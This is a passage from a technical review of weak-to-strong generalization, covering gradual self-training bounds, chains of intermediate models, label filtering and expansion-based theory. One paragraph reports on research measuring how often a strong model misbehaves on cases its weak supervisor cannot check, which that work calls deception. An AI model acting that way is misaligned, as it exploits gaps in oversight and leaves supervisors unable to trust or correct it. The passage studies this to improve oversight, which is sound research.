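A one-dimensional example shows why this can work when a single jump fails. Suppose healthy films have a brightness of 0 and pneumonia films a brightness of 2, so the best cutoff is 1. Both values rise by 0.8 a year. After one year they are 0.8 and 2.8, and the old cutoff still labels every film correctly. Training on those labels moves the cutoff to the new midpoint, 1.8. After two years the values are 1.6 and 3.6, and the cutoff of 1.8 still labels every film correctly. But the original cutoff of 1, applied directly to the films from year two, labels them all as pneumonia. Self-training can't fix this, because every pseudo-label is the same.

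Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifying photographs of high school seniors by gender. They had labels for 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested the classifier on 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. The original classifier scored 98% on its own period and 75% on the later one. Self-training directly on the later photographs gave 77%, and self-training on all the unlabeled photographs pooled together gave 79%. Self-training in date order through the 14,000 photographs between the two periods gave 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, self-training directly on the most rotated digits gave 33%, while self-training in small steps gave 88%.

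Each step has to change individual examples only slightly, because a small change in the overall mix is not enough. In another version of the digit experiment, the intermediate sets mixed nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and the rotated share rose by 5 percentage points at each step. Each set was statistically close to the one before, but none contained partly rotated digits, so the two groups remained about 55 degrees apart. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, about the same as the direct jump.

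### How errors compound

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers linear classifiers whose weights have a maximum size R. The cap implies a margin of 1/R, the distance that training tries to keep between the boundary and the data. The step size ρ is the farthest that any point has to move when one matches each class's points in one period with its points in the next. The theorem requires ρ < 1/R, so no point may move by more than the margin, and it requires the class balance to stay constant. With n unlabeled examples in the new period,

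new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + a term that shrinks as 1/√n.

The loss ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes points that are misclassified or too close to the boundary, and α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could reach on the new data.

Smaller steps lower the multiplier for each step but add more steps, and the bound on the loss doubles at each step even when ρ is tiny. The table shows this tradeoff for a total shift of 1.8 margins, assuming unlimited data and perfectly separable classes.

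| Number of steps | Shift per step, in margins | Multiplier per step | Multiplier over the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 2 | 0.9 | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 175 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.4 | About 7,450 |

A starting loss of 0.1% gives a bound of 12.5% after three steps, but after ten steps the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. These are worst-case bounds, but Kumar and colleagues also constructed data on which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabeled examples. In that construction, a loss of 1% can reach 50% within 14 rounds.

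Errors don't always compound. If each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the clouds move slowly, and the first classifier is already close to the best one, then with unlimited unlabeled data every round recovers the best classifier exactly, because the shape of the data corrects the labels at each step. If the classes are perfectly separable and the first classifier makes no errors, later classifiers make none either.

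The method also needs a way to make the classifier change, because a model trained on its own probabilities already fits them and may stay the same. Kumar and colleagues therefore used hard pseudo-labels and regularization (techniques that restrict how a model can fit its data). On the rotated digits, accuracy fell from 84% to 46% without regularization and to 44% with soft labels.

### Three rounds on chess puzzles

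Bootstrapping through larger models instead keeps the data fixed and changes the model, so the theorem does not apply. Nobody has a measure of capability that could replace ρ. A practical substitute is to measure how the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) changes as the gap between supervisor and student widens.

Burns and colleagues tried the idea on chess puzzles, in which the model had to give the best move. With plain weak-to-strong training, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. It was near zero for the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor, it fell as student size increased. This suggested replacing the one large step from supervisor to student with several small ones.

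Burns et al. (2023) ran three rounds of weak-to-strong training on chess puzzles, passing the labels through two models of intermediate size before the largest. They trained the first supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with ground-truth labels and used 50,000 new puzzles for each round, because a model that relabeled its own training puzzles could repeat the labels it had learned from. The chain improved performance gap recovered (PGR), most of all for the largest students. Accuracy flattened under direct supervision as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but it kept rising with the chain.

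Comparing students only with their supervisors leaves out what the students could do before puzzle training. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included many chess games, and Burns and colleagues found that some students trained by much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Some of the chain's advantage may therefore come from avoiding the harm a very weak supervisor does.

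In preliminary experiments, passing labels through a chain of intermediate models brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Burns and colleagues explain that performance gap recovered (PGR) in those settings stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was no drop in PGR for smaller steps to prevent.

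That explanation is probably incomplete. Suppose four models have strong ceilings of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the smallest supervises the rest. If a single large step recovers 10% of the gap and each small step recovers 50%, direct training reaches 43%, while the chain reaches 45%, then 52.5%, then 61.25%. If the large step also recovers 50%, direct training reaches 55%, which is still below the chain's 61.25%. The chain should therefore give some gain even when PGR is constant. This calculation assumes that an intermediate model trained on weak labels supervises as well as one that reached the same score with ground truth, which may be wrong.

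### Chains since 2023

The most direct evidence against the assumption comes from *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by how likely it would have been to write that token. The original teachers were trained by reinforcement learning, with their answers checked against the correct ones. Every chain reached a lower peak score than direct transfer from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers in the chain scored higher than that teacher. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the chain reached 76.8% and direct transfer 77.7%. Longer chains ended slightly lower.

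The difference is under one point and the experiments appear to be single runs, so it is safer to assume that the chain brought no benefit. Bao and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling a teacher's size without changing its score leaves the student with about 21% more errors. An intermediate model in a chain is large for its score, which makes it a worse teacher by this formula. But the formula isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers needed data from the chains to separate the effect of size from the effect of score.

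Larger teachers did help when they had trained on correct answers themselves, raising the 14-billion-parameter student's peak from 77.7% to 87.3%. An intermediate model that learns only from the previous model in the chain lacks this advantage.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, returned to chess with Qwen3 models and found a small gain from a plain chain. They then added a filter, a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict whether the teacher's move is right. The student trains only on the moves with the highest predicted reliability. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each student solved. The labels start from a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters, which solved 6.9%.

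| Training method | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Direct, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

At the largest size, the chain gained one point without filtering and four with it. Kumar and colleagues had earlier used a cruder filter in gradual self-training, dropping the 10% of images on which the classifier was least confident at each step.

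Most of the filter's benefit came from which puzzles it chose for training, and it favored easier ones. In a separate test without the chain, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6% when it trained on the same puzzles with the dataset's own answers. The filtered students' lead over ground truth therefore does not mean that weak labels beat correct ones. The filter also has to learn from puzzles with known answers, so this chain depends on seed labels in a way the plain chain does not.

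### What the chain does to the strong model

A student can beat its supervisor and still be worse than it was before training. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the trained model also beats the untrained strong model. In one of their tasks, the weak model taught the strong one to answer like a pirate. The persona is unrelated to factual accuracy, so they could measure how well the student learned it separately from how much accuracy the student lost.

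Their chain ran from a weak model to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4o mini. They ran it with four weak models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. On a small set of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, content scores after the chain ranged from 2.9 to 5.3. Style transferred well, scoring 7.9 or higher for three of the four weak models.

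Somerstep and colleagues compared the chain with a method they call refinement. They showed the strong model some of the weak model's answers as examples, had it write new answers, and trained it on those. Content scores on the same questions then ranged from 7.1 to 7.6, and style scores were similar to the chain's for the same three weak models. They concluded that the chain gave some protection against the loss of accuracy but still corrupted the strong model too much. The intermediate model passed on many of the weak model's mistakes along with the persona.

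Intermediate models had a more favorable effect on errors that the supervisor can't detect. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) measured how often a strong model misbehaves in cases outside its weak supervisor's knowledge, which the paper calls deception. Placing one intermediate model between the weak model and Mistral-7B improved generalization and consistently lowered the deception score, probably because the intermediate model's knowledge covers some of the cases that the weak model's doesn't. The paper claims only that the chain mitigates the problem "to some extent".

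### When the first link is a person

For superhuman models, the first labels in the chain would come from people. The argument for bootstrapping is strongest at this step, because people should make fewer mistakes when supervising a model slightly ahead of them than one far ahead. How well the later steps work depends on what happens to those mistakes.

The first model in the chain should remove most of the radiologist's random errors, but it can reproduce a systematic one, such as labeling early pneumonia as healthy. Its labels may then repeat that mistake more consistently than the radiologist's own did, and the next model is trained on them.

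In Somerstep and colleagues' linear model, a student that simply fits a weak supervisor's biased answers has an expected error at least as large as the squared bias, however many examples it sees. A chain of such students would pass the bias on to the last one. Pulling the student toward its original state doesn't generally solve this problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) points out that the original state is biased too, and that a mixture of two biased sources usually can't recover the right answer.

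Real students don't always reproduce their supervisor's errors, and a more capable model may know the right answer. This helps less when the models share a blind spot. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* examined the test questions that the weak supervisor got wrong and that the strong model also got wrong when answering from its own elicited knowledge. After weak-to-strong training, the student answered only about 12% of these correctly. If three successive links each corrected 12% of the shared errors they received, 68% would remain.

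Passing labels through a chain of models close in size may make students copy more of their supervisors' errors. A student copies fewer of these errors when it is much larger than its supervisor, so with small steps each student copies more of them, but the next student gets better labels. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the task, and measuring it requires ground truth.

People could try to catch inherited errors by checking each link, as the filter in the chess chain does with puzzles whose answers are known. They may be able to provide such answers for the first model or two, but checks further up the chain would need answers to questions that people can no longer judge reliably.

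## Other borrowed methods and the errors they cannot remove

The confidence loss and the chain of intermediate models were two of the more successful ideas that Burns and colleagues tried. They also tested a longer list of methods from research on semi-supervised learning, noisy labels and robust fine-tuning. Most did no better than plain training on the weak labels, although they have a good record on ordinary problems. The experiments were preliminary and Burns and colleagues didn't tune every method fully, so better tuning might still make some of them work.

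### Methods that brought little or no gain

One way to handle bad labels is to discard the doubtful ones. If a labeler's confidence tracks its accuracy, its most confident labels contain fewer mistakes, and a learner may do better on a small clean set than on a large dirty one. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisors were typically well calibrated, so when their confidence was 80%, they were right about 80% of the time. Even with this usable signal, the filter helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate. Once label accuracy reached 70% to 80%, it stopped being useful on both the language tasks and chess.

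A likely reason is that filtering discards most of the training data. Keeping 10% of 10,000 labels leaves 1,000, most of them for questions the supervisor finds easy. A student that already averages out some of the supervisor's mistakes gains little from cleaner labels to offset this loss.

Consistency training relies on the smoothness assumption that similar inputs, such as a photograph and a slightly cropped copy, should belong to the same class. Penalizing different predictions for the two versions spreads the effect of each label to nearby inputs. For language, Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase each question and added a loss that rewarded it for giving the same answer to both versions. They saw no improvement on the datasets they selected.

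Research on noisy labels offers losses that limit how far a single wrong label can move the model. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes hardest on the examples that the model fits worst, and when mistakes are random, those are often the mislabeled ones. Burns and colleagues tried the generalized cross-entropy loss, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018:

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label and q lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 5% keeps about 12% of its usual influence, while a label at 90% keeps about 93%. Students trained this way did no better than with ordinary cross-entropy. Burns and colleagues also added random noise to the weak labels. The students then copied the supervisor less well,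 especially early in training, but they ended up no more accurate.

Regularization helps against random mistakes because a model needs a lot of flexibility to memorize thousands of unrelated exceptions. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, but neither helped significantly. LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a low-rank change in each layer's weights, did not help at any rank they tried. Two methods from robust fine-tuning also failed to beat plain training. One averages the model's weights over the course of training, and the other trains a linear probe first so that fine-tuning does less damage to the pretrained representation.

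Early stopping improved results, but finding the best stopping point required ground truth, which a real supervisor would lack. Networks tend to learn the broad pattern in their labels before the exceptions. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data, so it was learning the supervisor's errors without seeing any example twice. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points compared with training to the end. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels left the student about 10 points short of the best result.

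### Unlabeled text that did help

Plain weak-to-strong training was weakest on reward modeling, where PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues improved these results with unlabeled data. Their dataset held conversations with a chatbot, at least two candidate responses to each, and people's judgments of which response was better. Before the weak-to-strong step, they fine-tuned the student to predict the text of all the conversations and responses, including the responses that people had ranked worst, without using the judgments.

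This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. Because it also improves models trained on correct preferences, Burns and colleagues gave the strong ceiling the same extra step, and the gain held against that higher ceiling. PGR also improved when both supervisor and student had the extra step. Combining generative fine-tuning with early stopping on ground truth brought PGR to about 30–40%, competitive with the language and chess results.

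Generative fine-tuning changes the student's representations before it sees any weak labels, with the aim of making the relevant concept more salient, whereas the methods that failed mostly changed how the student fits those labels. Burns and colleagues point to earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews learned to represent sentiment internally without sentiment labels. In classical terms, the unlabeled text helps to form the clusters, so less has to be learned from the labels. But the method doesn't select the concept that the supervisor wants. Text from product reviews could make the type of product more salient along with the sentiment.

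Some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned from the text what good responses look like. Burns and colleagues suggest that later work remove this advantage by collecting responses only from weaker models.

### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Classical theory about noisy labels mostly assumes that mistakes are random given the true class. Suppose a labeler says "no" to a fraction a of the true "yes" examples and "yes" to a fraction b of the true "no" examples, regardless of their other features. In a large group of similar examples, the share of "yes" labels then approaches 1 − a if the true answer is "yes" and b if it is "no". If a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, the shares are 70% and 40%. As long as a + b is below 1, the "yes" groups have the larger share, so a learner with enough data can separate the two classes despite poor labels.

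A weak supervisor's mistakes depend on the input. If similar questions all trigger the same misunderstanding, more labels from that supervisor don't help, as with the radiologist who misses early pneumonia. Burns and colleagues expected such errors to be much harder to handle than uniform noise.

This can explain why several of the borrowed methods failed. Generalized cross-entropy reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability. Once the student has learned the supervisor's misunderstanding, it assigns the wrong labels high probability, so they keep almost their full influence. Adding random noise that flips 20% of labels turns a supervisor's probability of 0.3 into 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, which is still below 0.5, so the more likely label is still "no". Regularization penalizes memorizing many unrelated exceptions, but it barely penalizes learning a single misunderstanding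 that accounts for all of them. A student can also apply the same misunderstanding to every rephrasing of an input, in which case it already satisfies the consistency loss.

Burns and colleagues did not check these explanations for each method, but one of their experiments shows how much the structure of errors matters. Students overcame random errors in the labels but not the errors of a weaker classifier. The experiment used science questions from the SciQ dataset, and both supervisors and students were linear probes. Each supervisor used only the first k of a language model's internal features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the other features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled another 13,000 for the student. The students agreed with these supervisors much more often than the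 supervisors were right.

Another version of the experiment combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping various fractions of the labels from a 300-feature supervisor. The student roughly recovered that supervisor's accuracy, so training removed the random errors but left the supervisor's own errors in place. For example, if the supervisor is right 75% of the time and random flips then hit 20% of its labels, the labels' accuracy falls to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. A student that behaves as in the experiment would return to about 75%.

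Another experiment compared six sets of labels for each language dataset, all with the same error rate as the weak supervisor. One contained the supervisor's actual errors. In the others, the researchers started from ground truth and flipped the labels of

- randomly chosen questions,
- the longest questions,
- the shortest questions,
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or
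- the questions that the strong ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between the sets even though the labels were equally accurate, so label accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a student will do. With the supervisor's actual errors, students often generalized well for a while and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest questions, which is an easy rule to learn. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training.

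### How closely students copy their supervisors

Agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, is a direct measure of imitation. It is more informative to measure agreement separately on the questions that the supervisor gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is then

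0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%,

and overall agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%. The student has outperformed its supervisor while still copying most of its mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found this kind of pattern with plain training on language tasks, chess and reward modeling, for models of every size.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though all of them trained only to match the supervisor's labels. The trend also appeared in cross-entropy loss, not just accuracy. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Two earlier studies of distillation, in which one network trains on another's predictions, had reported a related difficulty even when the student had enough capacity.

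Theorists have since offered several explanations for why students don't just copy their supervisors' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student has greater capacity than its supervisor, trains with heavier or different regularization, or stops training before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. It may be that none of these is strictly necessary. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies linear classifiers that fit their training labels exactly, so the student uses neither explicit regularization nor early stopping. The student could represent its supervisor perfectly, and the supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses. With enough of these labels, the student still becomes almost perfectly accurate, provided that its features emphasize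 the true direction more strongly than the supervisor's do. With too few, it does no better than guessing. Wu and Sahai deliberately excluded independent label noise, which they regard as a much simpler case.

Burns and colleagues do not expect the favorable trend with size to continue automatically. Their students had not trained to predict what small language models would say, whereas future models will have trained on a great deal of human writing. A model that has read thousands of radiology reports may easily learn radiologists' tendency to miss early pneumonia. If two models are equally good at a task, Burns and colleagues expect the one that more easily imitates its supervisor to generalize worse.

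The same concern applies to the failed methods. Burns and colleagues note that their own students fit the weak labels poorly, and that regularization could matter more for a student that can fit them well.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Several groups have returned to filtering, using signals other than the supervisor's stated confidence. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, ask the supervisor the same question several times, reordering the answer options or changing the wording, and measure how much its answers vary. If the supervisor answers five versions of a question with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the three distinct answers have shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and their entropy is about 1.5 bits. Five identical answers would have an entropy of zero. The filter keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. A gentler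 version keeps every question and multiplies the loss on each answer by a weight that depends on its share, here 0.42 for each of the two common answers and 0.16 for the rare one.

Tests of the filter covered four datasets and four pairs of models, all between 7 and 13 billion parameters. With equal amounts of training data, filtering beat plain training in 14 of the 16 combinations, tied in one and lost in one. Half of the wins were by less than a percentage point. The big gains came on an ethics dataset where plain training had left students with scores between 61% and 73%, below their supervisors' 79% and 89%. Filtering raised the students' scores to between 80% and 83%.

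This method needs no ground truth and no access to the supervisor's internals, so it could also work with human labelers. But it finds only mistakes on questions that the labeler answers inconsistently. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, half because of slips that vary with the wording and half because of a fixed misunderstanding. If the filter removes every slip and keeps a random sample of the rest, about 11% of the labels it keeps are wrong. Those errors all come from the misunderstanding, so a model trained on the labels can learn them.

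Filtering also tends to remove the harder questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a way to bring them back. The strong model first trains on questions that the weak model answers consistently, then labels the discarded questions itself. A second filter keeps the labels in which the strong model is most confident. This second stage is self-training, and it depends on the strong model's confidence being justified.

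Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, estimate whether the student can answer a question without help. They have the student answer science exam questions with known answers, then train a classifier to predict which questions it gets right. On the task of interest, the student trains on its own answer when the classifier's score is above 0.8 and on the supervisor's label otherwise. Before using a supervisor's label, they also move it slightly toward the labels of questions that the student represents as similar:

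new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × similarity-weighted average of the labels in the batch.

This classical use of the smoothness assumption can change a label by at most 0.1. When a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one, PGR on three datasets was as follows.

| Training method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak labels | 45% | 18% | 21% |
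| Smoothed weak labels only | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Student's own answers where it scores above 0.8, no smoothing | 67% | 38% | 38% |
| Both | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The corresponding gains in accuracy from the full method are modest, about 2.5 points on each dataset. The classifier also transfers unevenly. After training only on the science exam questions, it had an ROC AUC of 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It scored 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of commonsense reasoning, and 48% on school mathematics, no better than chance. A classifier trained on the mathematics questions reached 69%, so the student's activations held some of the information, but training on science did not teach the classifier to find it.

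The trust function of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the filter that improved their chess chains, uses the supervisor's activations. To test it on general knowledge, they trained it on a labeled exam benchmark and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. The table gives the student's average accuracy after training on examples chosen by different signals. Each of the two supervisors was the smallest model in its family.

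| Signal for choosing weak labels | OLMo2, 1B → 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| None (random choice) | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Supervisor's confidence | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Agreement between two weak supervisors | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 78.4 | 86.1 |
| Supervisor's activations | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Ground truth instead of weak labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

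Choosing by the supervisor's confidence worked about as well as choosing at random, as Burns and colleagues also found at moderate label accuracy. Choosing by activations worked better, especially with the OLMo2 models, where random choice gained less than a point over no training. But the trust function got worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess moves. In this test the trust function, like the classifier from Lang and colleagues, used trusted labels from a similar task instead of trusted labels for the task itself.

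Even a perfect estimate of each supervisor's accuracy wouldn't settle which supervisor to use. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for linear students and squared error that a student inherits only the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent. Their example uses three independent features u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1, and a student that can represent only u and z. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is

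1.5² + 1² = 3.25,

and the student's is 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25, because it has lost a feature on which the supervisor was right. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the supervisor's error is

2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25,

and the student's is 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25.

The student is worse than its supervisor in the first case and better in the second. The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can resolve such questions. To choose among several supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how uncertain the choice remains given their students' predictions, but not on the size of the student's representation.

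## When self-training provably corrects its labels

Unlabeled data alone couldn't settle Li and Cai's example, so a guarantee needs a further assumption about how the truth relates to the data. The best-developed theory assumes that the examples in each true class are connected, so that small changes that don't change the diagnosis link most pneumonia films to many others. A mislabeled film then has correctly labeled neighbors, and a student that gives neighbors the same label can use them to correct the mistake.

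### Neighborhoods and expansion

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a theorem that covers neural networks. Earlier guarantees, such as Kumar and colleagues' for gradual self-training, mostly covered linear classifiers.

As in consistency training, they start from changes that shouldn't affect an input's class. Let B(x) be the set of all points within a small distance r of some altered copy of x. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap, and N(V) is the set of all neighbors of the inputs in V. Class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V that holds at most a fraction a of the class has

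P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P_i(V), 1},

where P_i is the share of the class. With c = 6, any small group of pneumonia films has a neighborhood at least six times its own size.

The theorem also uses the separation error μ and the classifier's instability. The separation error is the share of inputs x for which B(x) contains an input of a different true class, and it should be tiny if the allowed changes are harmless. Instability is the share of inputs x for which the classifier's answer changes somewhere in B(x).

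Expansion is an assumption about every film that could exist, because the films in an archive are too different from one another to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues checked whether the assumption was plausible for photographs using BigGAN, a model that generates images. They searched all the images BigGAN could generate for correctly classified neighbors of misclassified images and found close ones, much closer than the nearest matches among 100,000 sampled images.

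### The bound

The theorem requires pseudo-labels that are wrong on less than a third of every class. Call the worst class's share of wrong labels ā. Sets of up to that size must expand by a factor greater than 3, and c is the smaller of that factor and 1/ā. The student is the classifier that minimizes

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement with the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × instability,

and its error then satisfies

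student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

At c = 3 the first factor equals 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. Wei and colleagues calculate that classes shaped like round Gaussian clouds satisfy (0.16, 6)-expansion even with very small neighborhoods. In 10,000 dimensions r would be 0.015, and two typical members of a class are about 1.4 apart. If 16% of the labels in each class are wrong and μ is 0.5%, the student's error is at most 0.4 × 16% + 2.4 × 0.5% = 7.6%.

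Because c can't exceed 1/ā, the quality of the starting labels limits the theorem's guarantee. The table gives the best case, with the largest possible c and no separation error.

| Wrong labels in each class | Largest c | Guaranteed student error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 26% |

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pneumonia films are labeled "healthy", c is 6, and a perfectly stable student keeps 300 of these mistakes. Those 300 films have at least 1,800 pneumonia films in their neighborhood. At most 1,000 of those 1,800 are mislabeled, so at least 800 are labeled correctly. A stable student must call those 800 healthy too. It therefore contradicts at least 800 correct labels to keep 300 wrong ones, whereas correcting the 300 would contradict only 300 labels.

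The two quantities are equal when 6V − 1,000 = V, or V = 200. A student that disagrees with its training labels no more often than the true labels do can keep at most 200 of the mistakes. It can also make at most 200 new mistakes on correctly labeled films, since more would make it disagree too often. It therefore makes at most 400 mistakes, or 4%, which matches the formula.

This argument fails when the wrong labels have no correct ones nearby. Suppose the 1,000 mislabeled films are all early cases, and early cases form a group with no neighbors outside it. The group's neighborhood is the group itself, so c is 1, and a student can keep every mistake and still be stable. The overall error rate of 10% is well below the limit of a third, but the expansion condition doesn't hold.

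If the supervisor mislabels only 600 of these 1,000 early cases, and the group is so tightly connected that a stable student must give all of them the same answer, the student will label them all "healthy". That answer contradicts 400 of the supervisor's labels, whereas "pneumonia" would contradict 600. The error rate therefore rises from 60% to 100%.

The expansion assumption also rules out rival ways of dividing the data. Wei and colleagues prove a version of the theorem without labels. It assumes that sets of up to half a class expand, and the learner then recovers the classes but not their names. If pneumonia films from two makes of scanner have no neighbors in common, the smaller group can't expand and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem only assumes that there is no more salient division of the data, so such a division remains a threat in practice.

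Stronger alterations enlarge the neighborhoods and raise c, which is one explanation of why aggressive data augmentation helps in practice. But an alteration strong enough to blur out signs of early pneumonia also raises μ, and the bound multiplies μ by more than 2.

### A supervisor that leaves some inputs unlabeled

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, adapted expansion to a weak supervisor that may abstain. (This is a different Lang from the one behind the selective training method.) Their example is a crude rule that labels a movie review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise abstains. A student can improve on the rule by correcting its wrong labels and by answering well on the reviews it didn't cover.

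The outcome depends on what the student can represent. A student that only counts words can fit the labels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, but it learns nothing beyond the rule that produced them. A linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors reflecting its meaning, can't isolate those two words so easily. To copy the rule's mistakes, it would have to get other reviews wrong.

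The clearest case is one that Blum and Mitchell analyzed in 1998. Suppose that the supervisor labels patients from a blood test alone, that the student sees only the X-ray, and that among patients with the same diagnosis the two are independent. If the supervisor is wrong on a fraction α of a class and the student on a fraction e, they disagree on a fraction

d = α(1 − e) + (1 − α)e = α + (1 − 2α)e,

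which gives e = (d − α)/(1 − 2α). With α = 0.2, a student that disagrees with 26% of the labels is wrong 10% of the time. A student that disagrees with only 20% makes no errors at all, and no student can disagree less. The student has no way to predict where the blood test misleads, so it can only match the labels better by becoming more accurate.

Lang and colleagues generalize this with relative expansion between two sets, such as the correctly labeled and the mislabeled inputs of one class. Every sufficiently large part U of set B must have neighbors that make up more than c times as large a share of set A:

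P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B).

The independent case has c = 1. Only sets that some possible student could produce as its stable mistakes or stable correct answers have to expand, whereas the earlier theorem required every set to expand. This restriction is how the student's limitations enter the theory.

For a class with label error α below one half, the bound for labeled inputs is

student error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × share of unstable inputs.

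Here c measures how strongly the inputs that are correctly labeled and correctly answered expand into the mislabeled ones. If c = 0 and the student is stable, the bound is the disagreement plus α, a bound that holds for any student. If c exceeds 2/3, the middle term is negative. The theorem applies only if the student fits the labels reasonably well and is stable on most inputs.

For inputs without a label, the bound is

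student error ≤ max(q, (disagreement − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))) + (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × share of unstable inputs,

where q is the size below which sets don't have to expand. With c = 1, q = 0 and no instability it reduces to Blum and Mitchell's formula.

Most neural networks give a different answer on some slightly altered copy of almost every input, so they would fail a stability condition that a single such copy can violate. Lang and colleagues prove versions of both bounds for a student whose answer on most inputs matches its answer on most of their neighbors, but these versions require a stricter form of expansion that can't rely on a few rare links between inputs.

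### Measuring expansion on movie reviews

They tested the theory on IMDb reviews with the two-word rule as supervisor and a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings as student. A review's neighbors were its paraphrases. For mislabeled reviews, they needed neighbors that the rule labels correctly, so they had GPT-4 write paraphrases that included the right word.

Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained students on many different samples, computed the expansion of the set that each student produced, and kept the smallest value. This method can miss the set that expands least, so the measured c may be too high. The student's results in the table are the worst of five training runs.

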